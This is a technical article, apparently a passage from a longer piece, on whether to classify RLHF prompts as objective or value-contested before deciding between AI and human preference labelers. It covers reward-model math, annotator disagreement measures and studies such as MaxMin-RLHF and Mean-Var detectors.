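# Classifying prompts as objective or value-contested before choosing who labels preferences

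## Who supplies preference labels and why prompts are sorted first

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main method developers use to turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that gives useful answers. They collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a scoring model to the comparisons, and train the assistant to write responses that score well. Paid human annotators supplied the first comparisons. Language models now supply many comparisons at about a hundredth of the price or less, so developers have to decide which ones they can leave to a model. One proposal is to sort the prompts first, sending those with a right answer to an AI and those on which people's values differ to people.

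Classification has to handle prompts like the following three. One user asks for a Python function that sorts a list of numbers. Another asks at what temperature water boils at an altitude of 3,000 meters. A third asks how to discipline a six-year-old who keeps hitting his sister.

### From one comparison to a trained assistant

For the third prompt, the developer has the current model write two candidate responses. Response A recommends a fixed rule with a set penalty, such as an evening without television. Response B advises against penalties and suggests talking through what happened. The prompt and its two responses make up a preference pair, and the record of which response is better is the preference label. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that developers ask for comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one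 far more easily than they can write a good one. The chosen response only has to be better than the other, so it may still be incorrect.

Annotators often answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but most developers reduce this to a choice of A or B before training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a comparison does not record why the annotator chose A, or whether she was expressing her own taste or a view of the public good.

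The labels then train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the response's score. The usual link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. In the last stage, the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly, but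 they depend on the same labels.

The formula gives each response a single score, whoever is asking. Suppose 100 parents label the pair about the child, and 70 firmly prefer A while 30 just as firmly prefer B. The best-fitting scores differ by 0.85, because logistic(0.85) is about 0.70. The gap would also be 0.85 if all 100 parents leaned slightly towards A and each picked it seven times in ten. Similarly, the gap is zero both when two opposed camps split evenly and when nobody can tell the responses apart. A single pair of scores can't represent both groups of parents, because representing the 70 requires r_A to exceed r_B, while representing the 30 requires the reverse.

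*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version. A single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the population that gives feedback. The resulting loss to a group has a minimum, which rises as the group's preferences move away from everyone else's and as its share shrinks. A developer also can't easily recover the groups from the data afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof that no finite number of two-way comparisons alone can identify hidden types of annotator, which requires rankings of three or more responses.

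Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest preference into near-unanimity, depending on the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At a weight of 1, an assistant trained to the optimum would give responses A and B in the same 70:30 proportion as the parents' choices, provided the starting model wrote both equally often. Developers use much lighter penalties. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used a weight of 0.05 in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a comparison of AI and human labels at Google. At that weight, a reward gap of 0.85 makes A more than a million times likelier than B. Actual training stops short of the optimum but pushes in this direction.

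The experiments on this are small. Chakraborty and colleagues used a dataset of film reviews to set up two groups: a majority that cared about positive sentiment and hardly at all about length, and a minority that cared about conciseness and hardly at all about sentiment. The model they trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but did nothing to keep it concise, although short, positive text would have suited both groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model agreed with the best-served group 56% of the time and with the other two about 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 46.9%, worse than chance, so the study is weak evidence about how large the gap would be in a more accurate reward model.

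### Four label sources

Automatic checks are the cheapest source of labels. For the sorting function, the developer runs both candidates on some test lists, and if one returns the numbers in order while the other crashes, the working one is labeled as preferred. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert adds mathematics problems with known answers and instructions such as "respond in all lowercase", which a few lines of code can verify. In these narrow domains, pairs built from such checks can train a model better than pairs that someone judged for quality. The discipline prompt has no such check.

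An AI labeler is a language model that reads a pair of responses and picks one. Lee and colleagues gave theirs instructions, the text and both responses, then read off the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". The order of the responses affected its choice, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. According to Lambert, as of 2026 an AI label costs less than one cent, while a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars. At those prices, having four people label each of 10,000 pairs would cost at least $40,000, while an AI labeler would cost under $100 for the same pairs.

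Human labels also take time to arrange. In the contracts Lambert describes, a smaller purchase costs about $500,000 and is delivered over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard much of the early batches. Vendors book annotators for coding and mathematics weeks ahead. A team that wants to try an idea the same day will therefore use an AI labeler.

AI labels cost less than human labels, and they did not produce worse models when Lee and colleagues trained models both ways and asked people to compare the results. For summaries, people preferred the AI-labeled model 71% of the time, and the human-labeled model 73% of the time, over a baseline trained on example summaries but not preference labels. Compared directly, the two came out even. On a test of harmlessness, raters judged 88% of the AI-labeled model's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-labeled model. These figures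 are averages over raters, so they don't show whether some group of readers lost out. The team also found that AI labels matched human ones on summaries 78% of the time with the best instructions, but that test excluded close calls because the team had first removed every pair on which the human annotator was not highly confident.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Random errors, such as those a tired annotator makes, cancel out over enough labels, but an AI labeler's biases repeat across labels. Human data is low in bias only relative to the people a developer hires, who may not resemble the public. Frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some pipelines send the hardest items to people and the rest to an AI. Sorting by difficulty, however,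 doesn't separate objective prompts from value-contested ones. A hard proof and a disagreement over child-rearing can both be hard to label, but only the proof has an answer that a more skilled labeler would find.

### The case for sorting by contestedness

The AI labeler's consistency is a problem on contested prompts, where informed people prefer different responses because their values or needs differ. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts about disciplining children and asks one randomly chosen parent about each. If parents split 70 to 30, roughly 300 labels will favor the minority's side. The reward model will average over the disagreement, but the minority labels remain in the data, and a developer who suspects a split can look for them. An AI labeler that consistently favors penalties might return nearly 1,000 labels for that side, and nobody examining the dataset could tell that parents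 disagree.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges call ties more often on pairs of responses that divide people. They used two datasets in which several people had labeled each pair, and had a language model either name a winner or call a tie. In MultiPref, the model named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2, it did so in 57.3% and 64.6%, so it called ties somewhat more often on divided pairs, but the difference is too small for a developer to identify those pairs by the model's ties. One of the divided pairs resembles the child example. A user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet; one response rejects the idea and the other lists some. In MultiPref disputes where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying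 response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

An AI labeler can return probabilities instead of a single winner. Lee and colleagues kept these probabilities, so a label could be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. They measure one model's uncertainty between two answers. Nothing in the procedure ties them to the share of people who would choose each answer, so a model can be nearly certain about a question that divides the public.

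Developers can also lose minority opinions when human panels supply the labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recounts that HelpSteer2's developers first published only the mean of their annotators' scores. They could release the individual labels later because they had already collected them.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives the fullest argument for treating objective and value-contested questions differently, based on the role an annotator's judgment plays in each. On a factual matter, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the judgment is evidence. The developer should choose annotators for their expertise, may take disagreement as a sign of error, and can reasonably settle it by majority. On a community's standards, such as whether a phrase is offensive, the annotators have to resemble the community, and the developer should record the percentage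 who object. When reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard decides the question, a judgment is not evidence. Either the developer makes the choice and takes responsibility for it, or a representative group makes it, with whatever authority being representative gives the group. A procedure that suits one kind of question can ruin the labels for another. For example, dropping annotators who often disagree with their colleagues may improve labels on medication doses, but it removes minority views from labels on contested questions.

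If a question has a right answer, it matters little who supplies it, so a cheap, accurate AI labeler will do. But replacing people with a model changes the answer when it depends on whom the developer asks. A prompt classifier, which is a rule or model, would therefore mark each prompt as objective or contested before anyone labels it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large joint human-AI labeling effort, already uses a similar split. It separates objective from subjective pairs and finds that AI labels match human ones less often on the subjective pairs (63% against 75%).

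Coyne, however, argues for a slightly different scheme that divides the labeling by dimension, with separate procedures for accuracy, tone and offensiveness, and concedes that this requires more computation. Classifying whole prompts is simpler, but a single prompt can raise both factual and contested questions. One of Coyne's examples is whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne still wants democratic input on whether the assistant should state it.

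Of the three prompts, the one about boiling water looks safest to give to an AI labeler. Water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 meters, and if two judges disagree about that, at least one of them is wrong. The sorting function looks nearly as safe, since tests can show whether it works. But on the discipline prompt, two well-informed parents can disagree about whether response A or B is better without either being wrong. A classifier would presumably send the first two prompts to an AI labeler and the third to a panel.

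How to handle a pair is less clear when both candidates are correct. Such pairs may be common among those left to label, because a developer who uses automatic checks has already settled the pairs in which only one candidate works. One sorting function might be a single call to Python's built-in sort, and the other twenty commented lines that show how the algorithm proceeds. One answer about water might give only the figure, while the other also explains air pressure and how much longer the pasta will need. A student and a professional programmer could well choose differently between the two functions, but only labels from both could show whether they do so often enough to matter.

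## What makes a prompt contested and how to measure it

Suppose a developer has four annotators compare the two sorting functions, and they split two to two. They may have split because students and professionals need different code, because two of them overlooked a bug, or because none of them cared much either way. The recorded votes are the same in each case, so a prompt classifier trained on such votes will treat the cases alike unless the developer first decides which kinds of disagreement make a prompt contested.

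### Four causes of disagreement

Some disagreement is error, as when an annotator picks a response that gives the wrong boiling point for water.

Some disagreement comes from ambiguity in the request. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who tells the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduces itself as robust and scalable, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Annotators who disagree about which is better are guessing what the user wanted, which the user could clarify in one sentence.

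Individual taste also divides annotators. Another prompt in the same data asks for a refried-beans recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and annotators preferred different versions. Nobody misread anything, and an annotator's age or religion would presumably do little to predict which version she liked.

Finally, groups of people can differ in their values or needs, as parents do on the discipline prompt.

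Only differences in values or needs make a prompt contested, because the winning response can then depend on whom the developer asks. Differences in taste don't have this effect. If 60% of every group prefers the first bean poem, any mix of groups will favor it by about 60 to 40. An AI labeler could still pick that poem every time and make the assistant's poems monotonous, but no group would lose out to another.

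The text of a prompt doesn't show whether a preference about the answer is a taste or a need. A preference for short answers is a taste if it is equally common in every group of people, and a need if it is found mainly among experts who already know the background.

Other classifications use different categories. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which builds on a literature review and interviews, separates instructions too vague to determine a label from items with too little information to determine one. It also lists subjectivity, where a label depends on the annotator's values or beliefs, and suggests better instructions or a revised labeling scheme as the remedy. That makes sense when a developer wants annotators to apply a single standard, such as a content policy. But if the developer wants to learn what people prefer, telling every parent how to judge the discipline responses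 would only hide their disagreement.

### Telling error from preference

A developer can detect some errors by asking the same person the same question twice, because careless answers often change within a week but values seldom do. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. One annotator gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no opinion to report. In another 14, people seemed to have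 formed a view on the spot, as when one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The team selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these proportions describe the kinds of inconsistency, not how common it is. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, which is a better measure of how common inconsistency is.

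In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, removing inconsistent annotators raises the average rating. The less consistent half rated prompts 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Dropping the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

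Retesting also misses annotators who interpret the instructions differently but consistently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will give the same answer when retested, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether a question works differently in different groups.

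Annotators' stated reasons give another check. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used HateXplain, a set of social media posts in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. The study compared pairs of annotators who had labeled the same post differently, using posts on the border between hateful and offensive. For each pair, it divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. The result was at least 0.3 for 73% of pairs and above 0.5 for 58%, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Most pairs had therefore noticed much the same thing but judged it differently. This makes misreading an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the annotators had different values or some were just stricter graders.

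### What annotators disagree about in practice

Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand why annotators had disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each, who chose a response and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The team counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When the team counted only pairs in which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, the figures were 11% and 15%, so which dataset shows more disagreement depends on the threshold.

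The original taxonomy sorts the diverging pairs into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can belong to several. The taxonomy doesn't assign categories to the four causes, but most of them fit one or two.

| Category | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% | Ambiguity |
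| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% | Taste or need |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more pleasing | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% | Need |
| Safety | Whether to hold back because of possible harm | 16% | 0% | Values |
| Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as impossible | 4% | 4% | Error or ambiguity |
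| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to do what the user asks | 5% | 4% | Values |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% | Values or taste |
| Errors | Whether a mistake is there and how much it matters | 14% | 24% | Error |

The clearest conflicts of value are over safety and whether to comply. Disputes between two refusals can also be conflicts of value, when one lectures the user and the other simply declines. All three kinds of dispute occur mostly in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. In HelpSteer2, only the disputes over whether to comply, 4% of the total, are clearly conflicts of value. A classifier trained to predict disagreement in HelpSteer2 would mainly detect differences in length and layout.

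Differences in complexity are harder to classify as objective or contested. In one example from the data, a user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wants an explanation. The two responses assume different amounts of physics knowledge, so each suits a different reader. No moral value is at stake, but the prompt counts as contested if readers' needs depend on their expertise.

These percentages are approximate. When three members of the team independently coded the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the exact set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The categories also describe what people disagreed about, but not who took which side. To find out whether beginners and experts split over Schrödinger's cat, a developer has to know which annotators are beginners and which are experts.

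### Vote split, entropy and variance

The simplest measure of disagreement is the vote split, the share of annotators who choose each response. If p is the share who prefer response A, an 80-to-20 split in favor of A means p = 0.8.

Entropy measures how evenly the votes spread over the options. For two options it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which gives 0 when everyone agrees, 0.72 for an 80/20 split and 1 for an even one. With two options, entropy ranks prompts exactly as the vote split does. It becomes more useful when annotators answer on a scale of five or more steps, where one number can summarize the whole spread.

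Neither measure takes account of who cast the votes. Variance can, because it divides into a part between groups and a part within them. Count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, and the variance of the votes is p(1 − p). Then

p(1 − p) = Σ w_g (p_g − p)² + Σ w_g p_g (1 − p_g)

where w_g is group g's share of the panel and p_g is the share of that group who prefer A. The first sum is the between-group variance, which grows as the groups' averages move apart. The second is the within-group variance, the disagreement that remains among members of the same group.

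Suppose a panel has 80 people from group M and 20 from group N, and there are two prompts, each with a pair of responses.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of M who prefer A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Members of N who prefer A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Whole panel | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Entropy | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Between-group variance | 0 | 0.09 |
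| Within-group variance | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The between-group variance on prompt 2 is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.018 + 0.072 = 0.09, or 56% of the total, while on prompt 1 it is zero. A reward model would learn the same score gap of 1.39 from both prompts, and a classifier trained on vote splits or entropy would treat them as equally contested. But the developer could hire from either group for prompt 1 and expect the same result, whereas training the assistant towards A on prompt 2 goes against the wishes of four in five members of N.

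The between-group share also depends on how many members of each group are on the panel. If N made up 5% of the panel instead of 20%, with everybody's opinions unchanged, the share on prompt 2 would fall from 56% to about a third. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), a framework for analyzing disagreement, includes a measure that depends less on group size. It divides the agreement among members of a group by the agreement between members and everyone else. Two members of N make the same choice about two thirds of the time on either prompt. A member of N and a member of M agree 68% of the time on prompt 1 but only 23% on prompt 2, so the ratio for N is about 1 on prompt 1 and nearly 3 on prompt 2. GRASP's own formulas are more elaborate and apply to a whole dataset at once. To check whether chance could explain a result, the framework shuffles the annotators' demographic labels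 many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result as extreme.

A developer has to calculate the between-group variance for each pair of responses before averaging, because pooling votes over many prompts to get larger groups can hide differences between the groups. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, a study of annotations for toxic language and hate speech, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) show that opposite splits cancel out. If men call only the first of two comments toxic and women call only the second toxic, pooling the two makes men and women look alike. Preference data is especially prone to this because "A" and "B" are arbitrary names that mean something different in every pair.

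Choosing the groups is harder. If nobody had recorded who belonged to M or N, prompts 1 and 2 would be indistinguishable. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that annotators' gender and ethnicity explained part of the polarization in most of their datasets. But Xu and Jurgens report that demographic traits don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. They also cite evidence that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. A low between-group share for age or country is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is uncontested, since the people who disagree may differ by something the developer didn't ask about.

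Within-group variance mixes error with stable personal differences. If each annotator answered the same prompt more than once, the developer could split this variance further into differences between people in the same group and differences among one person's own answers. Someone whose answers keep changing is making errors or has no real preference. Consistent disagreement between members of the same group suggests a difference in taste, or in values that the recorded groups don't capture.

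### Why the responses and the panel matter

All these measures apply to a prompt and a specific pair of responses. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." If both responses say that healing takes time, religious and secular annotators will choose based on other qualities, such as warmth or clarity, and may well agree. If one response mentions the comfort of faith, the same annotators may disagree.

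*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a preference dataset called Community Alignment. The team, based mainly at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts covered everyday uses of chatbots, such as asking for productivity hacks or which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts, with four responses to each. One response was a language model's default answer. The researchers chose the other three to cover a range of values, with one at each end and a balanced one in the middle.

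For 70% of the prompts, the range was one of two scales that Inglehart and Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The researchers averaged each person's choices into a position on both scales. In every country most people were near the middle, but a substantial number fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

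They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive quadrant. They matched the preferences of 41% of people, where a match means that a person's average position was at least as high on both scales as the lowest model score.

Countries hardly differed on these prompts, although people within each country differed a great deal. A developer who grouped annotators by country would have found almost no variance between the groups and might have concluded that the disagreement was a matter of taste. The survey shows that values can affect choices on prompts that look as harmless as the one about productivity hacks. It can't show how often this happens with ordinary requests, because participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and the researchers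 had picked responses that differed.

Developers usually draw candidates independently from one or more models, and these candidates rarely differ in this way. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses to a prompt independently, the set included a traditional response 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, on average across models. An annotator who would have preferred a traditional response can't express that preference if the set doesn't include one. She picks the better written candidate, as other annotators do, so the prompt looks uncontested.

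The loss also affects training. The team labeled pairs with a GPT-4o judge that always favored one chosen value, then fine-tuned models on the labels. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals at expressing that value only about half the time, the rate expected if training had no effect. Using candidates from 21 different models didn't help. The team then told a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Traditional responses appeared in 60% of these sets and survival-oriented ones in 53%, and models fine-tuned on the sets won around 70–90% of comparisons.

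Other work supports the claim that models' responses resemble each other, though the degree is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' responses to the same open-ended prompt, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, and that much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Their reanalysis still found some of the effect.

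*Artificial Hivemind* also measured disagreement on individual pairs of responses, with 25 annotators comparing ten pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts. The entropy of their votes tended to be high but varied widely across the 500 combinations of prompt and pair, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over the options. The study reports this variation for all prompts together, so readers can't tell how much of it occurs between pairs that share a prompt. The high average also shows that annotators can disagree even when the candidates are similar. When two responses are about equally good, annotators may split for trivial reasons, and their disagreement would then have little to do with values.

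Measured disagreement depends on who is on the panel as much as on which candidate responses they compare. HelpSteer2's annotators all lived in the United States, and both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref recruited only people fluent in English, so neither dataset can be used to find prompts that divide Americans from Indians. In the worked example, a panel drawn only from M would prefer A on prompt 2 by 95 to 5, which would make the prompt look uncontested, while a panel drawn only from N would prefer B by 80 to 20.

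The form of the question affects which items look divisive. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 items from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The students rated each response alone from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. Two students labeled each item, and the researchers called it ambiguous if the two answers were at least three points apart. About 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons were ambiguous, but these were mostly different items, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 would mean identical sets. The overlap between the items that divided people and those that divided pairs of language models was below 0.07. Very few items were ambiguous under every format and for every set of annotators.

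Some of this instability is noise, because two annotators give only a rough idea of how divisive an item is. Individual students also weren't very consistent, favoring the same response in both formats 60% of the time. Two different students agreed on a comparison almost as often (59%), although the gap is wider after correcting for chance (0.50 against 0.40). The language models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so their result may not hold for the AI labelers of 2026. Still, a list of divisive items from one labeling project may not apply to another that asks the question differently.

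### Judging a prompt before its responses exist

A prompt classifier has only the prompt, so it has to predict how a panel would divide over responses that no model has written yet. The developer must also choose which measure of disagreement to predict. One option is the average between-group variance over the pairs that the current model is likely to produce, which indicates whether human labels would reveal a conflict in the next batch of data. Another is the largest between-group variance that any reasonable pair could produce, which indicates whether the prompt touches on something people disagree about. The request for productivity hacks might have a low average and a high maximum.

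Generating responses first helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts the spread of people's scores to rate five language models' responses to each prompt in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They averaged the results into a divisiveness score for each prompt. When they read the 50 highest-scoring prompts, they found 21 with disputes over whether to comply and 8 with an underspecified task. Models differ in what they refuse, so sampling five can reveal disputes over compliance, but it is much less likely to reveal a dispute when all five share a default. If every response to the discipline prompt recommends talking things through, the responses won't show that some parents would have chosen an evening without television, and the classifier needs that information from another source.

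## Predicting annotator disagreement from the text

A developer can train a model to estimate how much people would disagree about a new prompt, using an older dataset of similar text in which several annotators labeled each item. The model learns which kinds of text divided the annotators. The developer then pays for repeated labels once, instead of paying several people to label every new prompt.

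### Reward models that output a spread

A standard reward model gives each response one number, which can't represent disagreement between annotators. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) traced the problem to hidden context, their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The reward model's input contains the request and the response but not the student's income, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

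With enough comparisons of randomly chosen responses, the usual preference training provably ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. This count ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose 80% of students gain 1 point of benefit from a response that leaves out a grant, and 20% gain 50 points from one that includes it. Including the grant is better by 9.2 points on average, but leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher score.

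Their alternative, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a distribution of possible scores for each response. If the missing information matters, the distribution is wide. One summary measure is explained variance, the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. A low value suggests that the input lacks something that affected the labels. The method detected a conflict in Anthropic data where some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, with nothing in the model's input to show which instruction applied. But hidden context includes an annotator's momentary lapses as well as her income, so a developer can't tell from a wide distribution which of them caused it.

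Zhang and colleagues built on this idea to detect pairs of responses on which preferences diverge. Their Mean-Var model takes a prompt and one response and outputs the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of a normal distribution that describes the scores different people would give the response. If one person's scores for responses A and B are independent, the difference between them is also normally distributed, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B².

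To train the model, the team divided the range of score differences into the labels that annotators use. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label fits the actual votes. The model also allows for correlation between the two scores, because people tend to judge similar responses alike.

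The trained model flags a pair when the following value is low:

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

The weight λ sets how much the spread counts against the gap between the means, and the team tuned it on 500 examples. The table applies the formulas to two invented pairs. In both pairs, the scores are independent and A's mean is 0.5 higher, but people's scores vary much more in pair 2.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
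|---|---|---|
| σ_A and σ_B | 0.3 each | 1.5 each |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.42 | 2.12 |
| People who score A higher | 88% | 59% |
| People who significantly prefer A | 1% | 32% |
| People who significantly prefer B | almost none | 17% |
| People who call a tie | 49% | 18% |
| Flagging value with λ = 1 | −0.1 | −2.5 |

An ordinary reward model with the same gap of 0.5 would predict that A wins 62% of the time on both pairs. The Mean-Var model predicts that nearly everyone will call pair 1 a tie or lean slightly towards A. On pair 2, it predicts that about half the people will have a strong preference, and that about a third of those will prefer B.

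Zhang and colleagues tested how well different reward models identify response pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random pair of this kind above a random pair on which annotators agree, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-score models | 0.40–0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
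| Mean and spread, trained only on which response won | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-Var | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier over the scores 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

For the single-score models, the team treated a small gap between two responses' scores as a sign that annotators would disagree. This did slightly worse than guessing, because the gaps were about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Two much bigger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, also scored below 0.5, the level of guessing. Training single-score models on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's didn't help either, so to predict disagreement, a model's output has to include a spread of scores.

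The second row shows a training method from Siththaranjan and colleagues that ignores ties and the strength of preferences. The classifier in the last row needs separate scores for each response, which only HelpSteer2 has. The classifier predicts the share of annotators who would give a response each score from 1 to 5, then multiplies the shares for 1 and 5. The product is 0.09 if 30% would give a 1 and 30% a 5, and zero if everyone would give a 3.

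Even the best of these detectors has an AUROC of only about 0.65, meaning it ranks a diverging pair above a non-diverging one about 65% of the time. The pairs it finds also include disputes over length and layout, which are common in HelpSteer2, so its AUROC for value conflicts alone could be higher or lower.

### From responses to prompts

All these reward models need a response as input, but a prompt classifier has only the prompt. To rank WildBench prompts by divisiveness, Zhang and colleagues therefore scored each prompt by averaging the classifier's products over the responses of the five highest-rated language models.

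One unusual response can raise this average a lot. Suppose four models comply with a request and each response gets a product of 0.01, while the fifth refuses and gets 0.16. The prompt's score is then 0.04, four times what it would have been if all five had complied. This helps explain why 21 of the 50 top-ranked prompts involved disputes over whether to comply.

Of the three prompts the score ranks highest, two raise questions of privacy and decency on which people's values differ, and the third depends on what a model can do. In the first, a user links to a photograph and asks for a description of the person in it, including an estimate of height. The second asks for a suggestive fight scene between two video game characters, which one model wrote and another declined to write. The third links to a picture of an integral to solve. One model gave a solution, and another replied that it couldn't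 view images. For this prompt, a panel would add little to an automatic check of the answer.

Two of the three lowest-ranked prompts look contested. In one, a user asks how governments could make cars "second fiddle" to public transport. In the other, a 20-year-old hates his university course and is afraid to tell his strict father. People disagree about restricting cars and about how far adult children should defer to their parents. But the models answered both prompts with lists of sensible steps, so annotators had no side to take. If one response had advised the young man to respect his father's wishes and finish the degree, the predicted disagreement might have been much greater.

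A low score therefore means that the current responses are unlikely to divide the people who labeled the training data. This helps a developer who has already generated responses decide which pairs need a panel. A low score doesn't show that the prompt is objective, and the score can change if the developer switches to a model that tends to respond differently.

### Asking a language model how people would vote

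A developer without repeated labels to train on can instead ask a language model to estimate how annotators would divide. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 60 ways of doing this. They gave each model the annotation guidelines, told it to consider why people might disagree, and compared its estimate with the real votes. One of their five datasets came from HelpSteer2's preferences. The others covered hate speech and three kinds of emotion in online comments.

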